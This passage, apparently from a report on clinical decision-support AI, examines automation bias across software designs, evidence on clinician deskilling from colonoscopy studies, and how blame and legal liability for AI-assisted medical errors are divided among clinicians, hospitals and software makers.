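| Automated | Supervisor fails to notice a mistake, or takes over badly | Takeovers in experiments from other fields | How clinical supervisors would perform |

Nearly all the experiments with wrong advice resemble conventional support, because participants received a complete case and a statement from the software. They don't establish how risky a conventional product is, since some products give a score and others recommend an action. Experiments from fields such as aviation and process control suggest that this distinction matters. Researchers who pooled 18 of them found that more automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed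 and people had to take over. The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, although only six experiments provided evidence on this and most participants in the 18 were students.

Automation bias may therefore vary most within the conventional design, between tools that report a probability and tools that recommend an action. A sepsis alert that reports a 23% risk leaves the doctor to decide what to do, which keeps her thinking about the patient. One that recommends antibiotics lets her skip that thinking, even though she still has to sign the order. A hospital worried about automation bias should ask whether a product recommends actions, as well as whether it reads the record by itself.

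With integrative software, the usual measure of automation bias can mislead. A doctor who works from the software's summary may never form a correct first answer, because the summary leaves out the same fact that the software missed. Suppose this lowers *b*, her accuracy when the software is wrong, from 0.58 to 0.3. In 1,000 cases she would then abandon about 14 correct answers instead of 26, so her automation bias would appear to have nearly halved. But the combined accuracy of the doctor and the software would fall from 84% to 81%.

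The software may also collect evidence that she would have missed, as AMIE did when it asked about more warning signs than the clinicians. If that raised *a* from 0.78 to 0.85, accuracy would recover to 83%. These numbers are invented, so a hospital can't use them to determine which effect would be larger. But the example suggests that studies of integrative systems should include a group of clinicians who gather their own evidence, because a before-and-after comparison based on the software's summary would not detect the loss.

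An integrative system could spread the bias to other people. Once the software has written "suspected sepsis" in the notes, the day team may treat it as a colleague's conclusion and give it more weight than an alert. No experiment described above tested this. A hospital could reduce the risk by marking which entries came from software and whether anyone had examined the patient before accepting them.

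A collaborative workflow in which the clinician answers first makes automation bias easier to see, because her original answer stays on record if she changes it. The workflow doesn't necessarily reduce the bias, since some physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial still replaced a better answer with a worse one. If the software repeats her mistake, *p* would be lower in the formula, though to her it feels like two independent opinions agreeing.

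In the automated design, no clinician has a first answer to abandon, so *T* equals *p*. Automation bias instead affects the people who supervise the system. A supervisor who has seen hundreds of safe renewals may skim the next sample, and a nurse may assume that a ventilator that has adjusted itself all night is still getting good readings. Takeover experiments from other fields give reason to worry about both, but clinicians also have alarms, training and a patient they can examine. Clinicians may eventually lose some of the skill they need to take over, which is a separate problem from trusting the machine too much.

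Researchers could compare the designs directly by giving clinicians the same simulated patients and the same software errors, and randomly assigning each clinician to receive a score, a recommended action, a finished note or a comparison with their own first diagnosis. Another group could supervise software that acted alone. Each patient would need evidence that the software lacked, such as blood in a drain, so that researchers could count how many clinicians looked for it.

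## How clinicians' skills change with use

A clinician's right to override software protects the patient only if the clinician can tell when the software is wrong. If the junior doctor on the surgical ward can no longer recognise bleeding, she can still reject the software's diagnosis of sepsis but will have no reason to do so. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that people with strong skills are better at recognising and overriding AI mistakes. It also cites evidence that the usual design, a recommendation with an explanation, does little to build those skills.

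A hospital that measures only how accurate clinicians are with the software can miss a loss of skill. In the worked example of 1,000 cases, the clinician was right 75% of the time alone and 84% of the time with the software. If her own accuracy fell by eight percentage points in both easy and hard cases, and she otherwise used the software as before, she would be right 67% of the time alone and 80% with the software. If she also became more willing to accept good advice, correcting 75% of her errors instead of 60%, her accuracy with the software would return to 84%.

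### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrong

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine has taken over the task. A doctor who has diagnosed many postoperative bleeds might become slower to recognise one after years of relying on software. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling and mis-skilling. In never-skilling, the software does the work from which a clinician would have learned, so a new doctor who has only ever reviewed finished diagnoses might never learn to make one. In mis-skilling, a clinician learns the software's errors. For example, a doctor might conclude from faulty advice that fever and low blood pressure after bowel surgery always mean sepsis.

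Experience doesn't fully protect a clinician from never-skilling or mis-skilling, because a surgeon with 20 years of practice can still be a novice with a condition she has rarely seen.

*AI as Teammate* (2026) lists one clinical study as evidence of deskilling, one randomized trial for mis-skilling and nothing for never-skilling. The trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), involved 111 medical students early in their training. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation. This asymmetry is worrying, but the fall in accuracy could be automation bias. To demonstrate mis-skilling, researchers would have to show that students repeat the error later, without the software.

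### The Polish colonoscopy study

The one clinical study of deskilling concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. This is conventional support, since the doctor still handles the camera, searches the bowel and decides what to remove. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

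Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. Because the software was on for some days and off for others, the researchers could compare colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those from software-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies under the new arrangement to give the doctors time to get used to it.

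The 19 endoscopists (doctors who perform colonoscopies) had each done more than 2,000 of these procedures. In colonoscopies done without the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before it was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Detection fell by 6.0 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and declined at all four centres. A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

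### Objections to the study

The endoscopists' workload rose at almost the same time as the software arrived. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the period after the software arrived, including those that used it, compared with 795 in the period before. Busier endoscopists may have withdrawn the camera faster, leaving less time to look, but the researchers had no record of withdrawal times.

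Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more often male, which should raise it. Detection still fell after adjustment for age and sex. However, the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could adjust only roughly for the reason for referral.

Another result in the paper makes other explanations, such as workload, more plausible. On days with the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before it arrived. If they had come to depend on the software, switching it on should have restored their performance. The shortfall could be due to chance, but heavier workloads or different patients would also explain it, since they would reduce detection whether the software was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that if using the software makes doctors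 worse without it, trials that compare assisted with unaided colonoscopies exaggerate its benefit.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, similar to the fall in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level, but the endoscopists found only about 90 in total, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

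A change in attention also seems more likely than doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience forgetting within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less focused when they worked unaided, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, call such a change "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths might spend less effort on watching each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or misleading. In reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers said that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses,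 not to settle the question.

### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The paper shares an author with the Polish study. The trial measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

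| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was switched off, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its baseline. The inexperienced doctors' rate appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies, because some doctors with low detection rates did only a few in the last phase.

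However, the trial could have missed a real loss among the experienced doctors. The confidence interval for their change includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software also didn't help these doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it, which would make a loss of skill unlikely.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the endoscopists in their own study had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary and end when clinicians stop using the software. That would be reassuring about clinicians' underlying ability, but less so about their everyday work, because most hospitals that buy such software intend to keep using it.

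A Japanese study makes the temporary effect less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one centre for three years. Half the rooms had the software, and the doctors worked in both kinds, so their exposure was similar to that of the Polish doctors. The researchers matched 2,356 assisted colonoscopies with 2,356 unaided ones and found no decline in unaided detection over time. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

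The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that beginners did not take part and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software. The matching may also have been imperfect. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the unaided group and 16 in the assisted group, and the researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a rapid and lasting loss of skill is unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller loss or one that takes more than three years to appear.

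### Learning from the software

Training with detection software may also improve how well doctors perform without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with the software and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each doctor did after training. Those who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% against 7.1%).

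This study is the closest to a direct test of never-skilling, and its result suggests the opposite. But it had only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned, and one or two naturally careful doctors in a group of three could produce such a gap. Having 6,000 patients makes the estimate for each doctor precise, but it doesn't make the six doctors more representative of doctors in general.

This kind of software could plausibly teach well because it marks a growth while the doctor is looking at that part of the bowel, so she learns at once what she had overlooked. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts also taught their trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The doctors who had trained with software took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though the records lacked withdrawal times for 38% of patients.

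Doctors can't learn from the software how to find polyps that it misses. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that trainees would learn to look for the software's markings instead of the polyps.

The evidence is weaker for diagnosis, where feedback is slower and the skill is harder to measure. Clinicians at Penda Health triggered fewer red alerts as the study went on, but only a test with the software switched off could show whether they had become better clinicians. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses a study that linked using diagnostic software under senior supervision to stronger critical thinking. But the participants rated their own thinking, and people who reason well may be more inclined to use the software.

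### What each design leaves to practise

No study has compared how the designs affect skill, so what follows is inference. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes competence as something clinicians build through repeated problem-solving, mental effort and corrective feedback. This suggests that a design's effect on skill depends on what clinicians still do under it, how often they do it, and how they find out whether they were right.

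| Arrangement | Steps she still practises | How often | Feedback she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | All of them, though a score or marking may prompt her interpretation | Every case | The software's output at once, and the patient's progress later |
| Integrative | Reviewing a draft and choosing treatment | Every case, but she gathers evidence herself only when she doubts the draft | Little about questions that neither she nor the software asked |
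| Collaborative workflow, clinician first | Interpreting and choosing | Every case that uses the workflow | An immediate comparison with her own answer |
| Automated | Handling exceptions and checking samples | Seldom | Monitors in intensive care, but little for a renewed prescription |

The only clinical sign of deskilling comes from a conventional product, although conventional support looks safest on this list of steps. The Polish endoscopists who used it still carried out every step themselves. If the software affected them, it did so by changing how hard they searched, which the list doesn't capture.

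Integrative software probably threatens trainees' skills more than those of experienced doctors. A physician who has taken thousands of histories may notice that AMIE never asked about blood thinners, but one who has mostly read transcripts has had less chance to learn that the question matters. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) warns of doctors who are "fluent in editing but less practised in reasoning from scratch", which seems a likely result of a job that consists of approving drafts.

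A collaborative workflow leaves clinicians the most practice in reasoning and gives them feedback within minutes, but that feedback is only as accurate as the software. A doctor who correctly suspects bleeding but repeatedly gets "sepsis" from the software could learn to doubt her correct judgment, so she also needs to find out what the patient actually had.

Automated systems can sharply reduce how much practice clinicians get. In the small study of patients with acute lung failure, staff made only about an eighth as many manual ventilator adjustments with the software as without it. A nurse who trained on such a unit would get far less practice, and might have to take over just when the patient was too unstable for the software. But general practitioners lose little skill when the eye test for diabetes is automated, because few were expert at reading retinal photographs to begin with.

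Automation can also change the mix of cases clinicians see. Of the 1,000 chest X-rays in the earlier example, 40% were abnormal. Once the software had reported 218 of the normal ones, 51% of the X-rays left for radiologists would be abnormal. Radiologists would still get plenty of practice at finding disease, but less at recognising a plainly normal image.

### Ways to keep skills

Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the software off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov propose the same for trainees. This may not be enough, because the endoscopists in the Polish study already worked unaided in 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies, nearly half, and their unaided detection still fell. If the software caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it, but the cause may have been workload, in which case the study is not evidence for unaided sessions.

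Unaided practice might help doctors more if it came with feedback. The software could run silently while the doctor inspects a section of bowel and then, before she moves on, show her what it would have marked. She would have to search for herself, and the patient would still benefit from the software. This would need testing, since it might lengthen the procedure.

The BMJ article recommends that junior doctors form their own judgement before they see the software's. Everett and colleagues tested that order, but they measured how accurate the answers were at the time, not whether the physicians reasoned better alone some months later. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting access to AI in clinical care until trainees have basic competence. This restriction may suit diagnosis, where students have to learn to produce their own ideas. It fits less well with Orzeszko and colleagues'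 finding that doctors who had the software from the start later performed better when working without it.

Supervisors can help too. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a proposed teaching framework called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement). A registrar might ask a junior doctor for her diagnosis and the evidence behind it before discussing how she used the software.

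One remedy that researchers have tested is a contrastive explanation, which explains why the software's answer differs from the one the user would probably have given. The junior doctor might read that falling blood pressure suggests bleeding but that her patient's fever and raised lactate fit sepsis better. *Contrastive Explanations* reports that this can improve people's own decision-making skills. That finding does not establish whether clinicians would keep the benefit over months of ordinary work, and if the software is wrong, a persuasive explanation could make them more likely to learn its error.

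Whatever remedy a hospital chooses, it needs to know whether clinicians' unaided performance is falling. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without the software separately, which would reveal the hidden decline in the worked example.

Hospitals can't keep every skill in practice, and some are not worth the time. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) suggests asking how likely the software is to fail, for how long, and how important and urgent the task is. By that test, a doctor can safely forget how to calculate a risk score by hand, because the calculation can usually wait until the computer is working again. She still needs to be able to recognise a bleed, because that can't wait and because the software, even when it is running, may misdiagnose the bleed as sepsis with high confidence. The same paper notes that some people also value practising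 medical skills for their own sake. They would regret losing those skills even if the software never failed.

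## Who answers for an error

Suppose the surgical patient was bleeding all along. The software reported a high risk of sepsis, the junior doctor treated her for it, and nobody looked at the drain until the day team arrived at eight. The patient survived, but hours of low blood pressure permanently damaged her kidneys. She may want to know who was to blame and may also want compensation, but the person who deserves the blame isn't always the one who can be made to pay.

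Blaming someone for a harm is fair only if they had enough control over what happened and enough knowledge to act differently. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) links both conditions to an Aristotelian tradition. Ignorance is not always an excuse. A doctor who didn't know about blood in a patient's drain because she never looked may be to blame for not looking.

### The clinician's control and knowledge

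With conventional software, the junior doctor had almost complete control, because she chose what to examine and ordered the treatment. She may not have known how the program calculated its score, but she didn't need to know that to check the drain. If she had time to check, it is fair to blame her. The hospital should share the blame if it knew, but didn't tell its staff, that the software often mistook the ordinary effects of surgery for sepsis.

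With integrative software, she could still have refused to give antibiotics, but she knew less, because the draft note listed "suspected sepsis" and contained nothing about the drain. She couldn't tell whether anyone had checked it. How far she is to blame depends on whether she had the time and a reason to go to the bedside. If the hospital bought the software so that one doctor could cover twice as many patients, it can't fairly blame her for not repeating the work the software was meant to save.

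With automated software, no doctor took part. The nurse who gave the antibiotics might have noticed the drain, but she had no part in the diagnosis. A supervising doctor could not have corrected a case that the software never referred to her. Those who decided that software could treat surgical patients without a doctor had the most control, but they knew nothing about this patient.

A collaborative workflow can make the doctor easier to blame. If she wrote "bleeding" and changed it to "sepsis" after reading the software's answer, the record shows that she had the right diagnosis and could have acted on it.

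### Gaps and diffusion

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so it would be unjust to hold its maker or operator responsible for behaviour they could not sufficiently control. In medicine, a responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible. The automated version of the missed bleed could be an example, because the developers could not foresee this patient's case, the hospital saw only average results, and the nurse followed an order.

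Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies that technology creates such gaps. People often hold pet owners responsible for damage the owners could neither foresee nor directly control, and he sees no reason to treat software differently. He accepts that nobody can sensibly resent a machine, but argues that people can still control, manage and train it.

The pet example shows that a society can decide in advance who will pay, but it is less convincing about blame. If a dog bites a child after ten gentle years, the owner may have to pay the medical bills, but few people would blame her. The surgical patient could likewise receive compensation even if nobody deserved blame.

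Bleher and Braun describe responsibility diffusion, in which several parties could be held responsible and it is unsettled which. They neither deny that responsibility gaps exist nor try to fill them. Their example is a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. An ordinary tumour board is a meeting at which oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons agree on a patient's treatment. The digital version is a neural network trained on physicians' past decisions. It scores the options (surgery, radiotherapy or drugs that act on the whole body) and lists similar earlier cases.

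In one of Bleher and Braun's scenarios, the system recommends surgery for a patient whose health makes surgery dangerous. The clinician may disagree but follows the recommendation because the system has always been right before, and the patient is seriously harmed. Bleher and Braun ask whether it is fair to hold only the clinician accountable when developers, the software company and the hospital also contributed. It probably isn't, but a clinician who recognised the danger and went ahead has more to answer for than one who couldn't have seen it.

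Responsibility is harder to assign in their second scenario. The software runs correctly and the clinicians interpret its output sensibly, but the past decisions in its training data were biased against a group of patients, such as those who are overweight. Many people contributed to the harm, and perhaps none of them made an identifiable mistake.

Responsibility in hospitals was already diffuse. In Germany, according to Bleher and Braun, a head physician is legally responsible for the department and hospital management is responsible for staff and equipment, while a patient can also sue the attending physician personally. They think a responsibility gap results when nobody manages this diffusion. Like bystanders at an accident, each party may assume that someone else will act. They recommend building in ways to monitor and control the software, involving patients and clinicians in its design,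 and giving injured patients a way to complain and seek redress.

This account fits the surgical ward better than the idea of an unavoidable gap. Before the software went live, the hospital and the maker could have agreed who would test it on patients recovering from surgery and who would tell doctors about its weaknesses. But Bleher and Braun don't propose one division of responsibility for every system, so the patient can't learn from their account whom to approach about her kidneys.

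### Clinicians as liability sinks

When it is unclear who is responsible for an error, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. M. C. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply the idea to English medicine. A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal liability for a system she could barely influence. In their example, software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, but under National Health Service (NHS) guidance a professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable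 for it.

Software companies have a reason to prefer this arrangement. According to Lawton and colleagues, a product presented as support for clinicians reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one presented as making diagnoses. They compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful.

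The comparison with the driver is strongest for a supervisor who suddenly has to take over an automated ventilator. A doctor who reads a sepsis score usually has minutes or hours to act, so she has a better chance than the driver of preventing harm.

One reply to Lawton and colleagues is that whoever adopts a tool vouches for it. Doctors rely on laboratory machines that they couldn't build or repair, but they are still expected to choose a suitable test. Bleher and Braun discuss a related argument by the philosopher Alex London, who holds that evidence of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works. He says doctors' own decisions also rest partly on experience and association that are hard to explain. If London is right, a doctor needs to know how often the software is wrong and for which patients, which is much easier than understanding its calculations.

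But the hospital, not the junior doctor, bought the sepsis software and chose the threshold for alerts. She may never have seen figures on its accuracy. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against the hospital than against her. It applies more directly to a general practitioner who buys an automated eye test for her own practice.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an article on personal moral responsibility, disputes the view that clinicians lose little because their employers usually pay. It argues that a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally even if she pays nothing, and that a company with no prospect of liability has little incentive to improve its software beyond what is profitable. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians can suffer depression, anxiety or worse after an incident. Clinicians often cope by learning from what went wrong,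 but when the software is opaque, they may learn only to stop using it.

### The burden of proof

A doctor can also be faulted for departing from the software's advice. Braun and colleagues expect that as software improves, the burden of proof might shift towards the clinician who deviates from it. They think whether this is a problem depends on how strong the evidence is that following the software serves patients better in that particular situation. They also want clinicians to discuss the remaining uncertainty with the patient.

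If the junior doctor had rejected the sepsis diagnosis and sent the patient back to theatre, and the surgeon had found no bleeding, the junior doctor would have had to explain why she ignored a written warning. Either diagnosis carried a risk for her, but following the software is easier to justify at a hearing because its warning is already in the record.

Clinicians worry about liability both when software flags a risk and when it misses one. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought the blame would "still" fall on the doctor, who is supposed to oversee the system. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians feared that a patient's family could sue them for failing to act on a risk flag or acting too slowly. One asked what would happen if a flag appeared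 while she was off sick. Primary care doctors in *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* wondered who would be responsible if the software ruled out melanoma in a patient who had it.

For *Responsibility and decision-making authority in using clinical decision support systems* (2024), Funer, Tinnemeyer and Zacharias interviewed 27 German medical students and nursing trainees about such changes. The interviewees saw their responsibility as closely related to their authority to make decisions and their need for professional experience. This matches the two conditions for fair blame, since authority gives a clinician control and experience gives her some of the knowledge to use it. The sample was small, and the interviewees had not yet started work as qualified professionals, but they are the people most likely to be in the junior doctor's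 position, with formal authority and little experience.

### How the public divides blame

In *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) asked 1,653 people in Germany to judge a physician who was screening a patient for breast cancer. Each person read one of 16 versions of the story. Either an AI system or a colleague advised the physician, and the versions also differed in what the adviser reported, whether the report was correct and whether the physician followed it. Participants rated each party's moral responsibility from 0 to 6.

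The physician was rated most responsible in every arrangement. Advice from software did not reduce her rating, which averaged 5.22 with AI and 5.02 with a colleague. The adviser's identity made more difference to the ratings for everyone else. The following ratings are for cases in which the physician followed wrong advice.

| Party | Adviser was a colleague | Adviser was an AI system |
|---|---|---|
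| The adviser | 4.66 | 2.72 |
| Those who trained or developed the adviser | 1.97 | 3.56 |
| Hospital management | 2.37 | 3.19 |

Participants held developers and managers more responsible when the adviser was software than when it was a human colleague, but neither group's increase made up for the colleague's full share of responsibility. Across all wrong diagnoses, the responsibility ratings for humans added up to 15.77 with a colleague and 13.70 with AI. Krügel and colleagues call this difference a responsibility gap. The gap almost disappears if the total includes the AI system. Participants assigned the system some moral responsibility, though many ethicists think that makes no sense. Those who believed that machines might become conscious assigned it more responsibility.

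The totals should be compared with some caution, because respondents had one fewer human to rate when the adviser was software, and their ratings did not have to add up to a fixed amount. The separate ratings are more informative. They suggest that the public would support holding developers and hospitals responsible, but would still hold the physician responsible too.

When the physician wrongly overruled correct advice from the AI system, the developers' rating fell to 1.14. The physician's rating was about the same whether she followed wrong advice or overruled correct advice.

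### Mock jurors and AI advice

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from software, because courts favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a nationally representative sample of American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or five times that. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm.

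Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after excluding people who failed comprehension checks.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts usually rely on a medical expert they appoint, while American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides.

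| Advice and response | Care the patient received | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

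All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. Surprisingly, the two middle rows show no benefit to a physician who rejected the software's advice and gave standard care. In 2020, Americans rated her slightly lower than a physician who followed its advice to give five times the usual dose. In the later samples, the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings equivalent, but they mean only that a difference of medium size or larger is unlikely.

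The penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank among Americans from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. They may have become less impressed by medical AI, though the question's wording also changed slightly.

Participants in these studies judged a fictional physician with hindsight, after the harm had occurred, and whenever she had rejected the advice, the advice had been right. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most claims settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the software is wrong should usually reject its advice, because preventing the harm also prevents the lawsuit.

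Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied a case closer to the missed bleed, asking more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The percentages come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

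When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that software had flagged, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the software had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. A correct flag that a doctor dismisses can therefore become evidence against her. Bernstein thinks this could leave her worse off than if the hospital had no software.

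In another version of the brain bleed case, participants learned that half of the software's positive flags were false, and the share who held the radiologist liable fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a much larger share of the sepsis alerts were false, 98 out of 114. A doctor who missed one of the 16 real cases would have a reasonable defence if the hospital had recorded those figures. The patient's lawyer could use the same figures to ask why the hospital kept using the software.

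The order of work also affected the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that software had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan once, after seeing the software's result, compared with 53% if she first read it without the software and then again with it. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions. This gives doctors a legal reason to record their own diagnosis first, even though Everett and colleagues found no sign that doing so made physicians more accurate.

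### Malpractice, hospital liability and product liability

In a malpractice claim, the patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. According to Tacconelli and colleagues, American and German law both used to judge doctors' care mainly by what doctors customarily do, and have moved towards judging it by what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. If sepsis software becomes routine, a doctor who never looks at it may find it harder to show that she was careful. Tobia and colleagues predict that any legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as its use spreads.

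A hospital can be liable in two ways. Under vicarious liability, it answers for the negligence of an employee, such as a doctor, so the patient can claim from an organisation that is able to pay. But she must first show that the doctor was at fault. Alternatively, she can argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it didn't train staff to use the software. Lawton and colleagues consider the claim against the clinician easier, because it needs less evidence and a shorter chain of causes.

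A product liability claim is made against the maker. The patient doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. If the software is opaque, she may need expensive experts to prove this. The law in England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also predates modern software. Lawton and colleagues explain that the Act appears not to cover software supplied without hardware, and that courts assess whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so later updates don't count. A clinician who is liable to the patient can ask the software company to contribute, but the company may have excluded this in its contract.

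The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and lets courts consider how it changes by learning after its release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control.

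The directive makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the patient shows that it is likely, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The claim still requires a defect, and software with a disclosed miss rate of one in five is probably not defective just because it missed the patient's case. The directive doesn't apply in England, where Lawton and colleagues had called for similar reforms.

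Some proposals assign liability by how much the software does alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review, suggests that the developer should be liable for an autonomous tool when staff use it correctly, and the clinician for an assistive one, even if the software made the error. This rule is simple, but it gives developers a strong reason to call their products assistive. If such a product gathers all the evidence and drafts the diagnosis, the clinician could be liable for omissions she had little chance of detecting.

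The American Medical Association's policy on AI in health care also focuses on autonomous systems. The association says that developers of these systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and that they must accept it, carry insurance and state their liability in agreements with users. The policy would also make an organisation liable if it requires doctors to use a system and the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk. The association represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in these rules, and its policy is not law. But the first demand is at least workable, since the maker of LumineticsCore has already accepted liability by contract.

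### Who the patient could sue

The surgical patient's possible claims would vary by country, but broadly they would be as follows.

| Design | Clinician | Hospital | Software maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Malpractice, for treating sepsis without checking the drain | Vicarious liability for the doctor, or negligence if it failed to train her | Product liability, if the score was defective |
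| Integrative | Malpractice, for accepting the draft without examining the patient | Vicarious liability, or negligence if its staffing left no time for an examination | Product liability, if failing to consider bleeding was a defect |
| Automated | Probably none, unless a nurse or supervisor ignored a clear warning | Negligence in allowing the software to treat patients like her | Product liability, or a claim under any contract in which the maker accepted liability |

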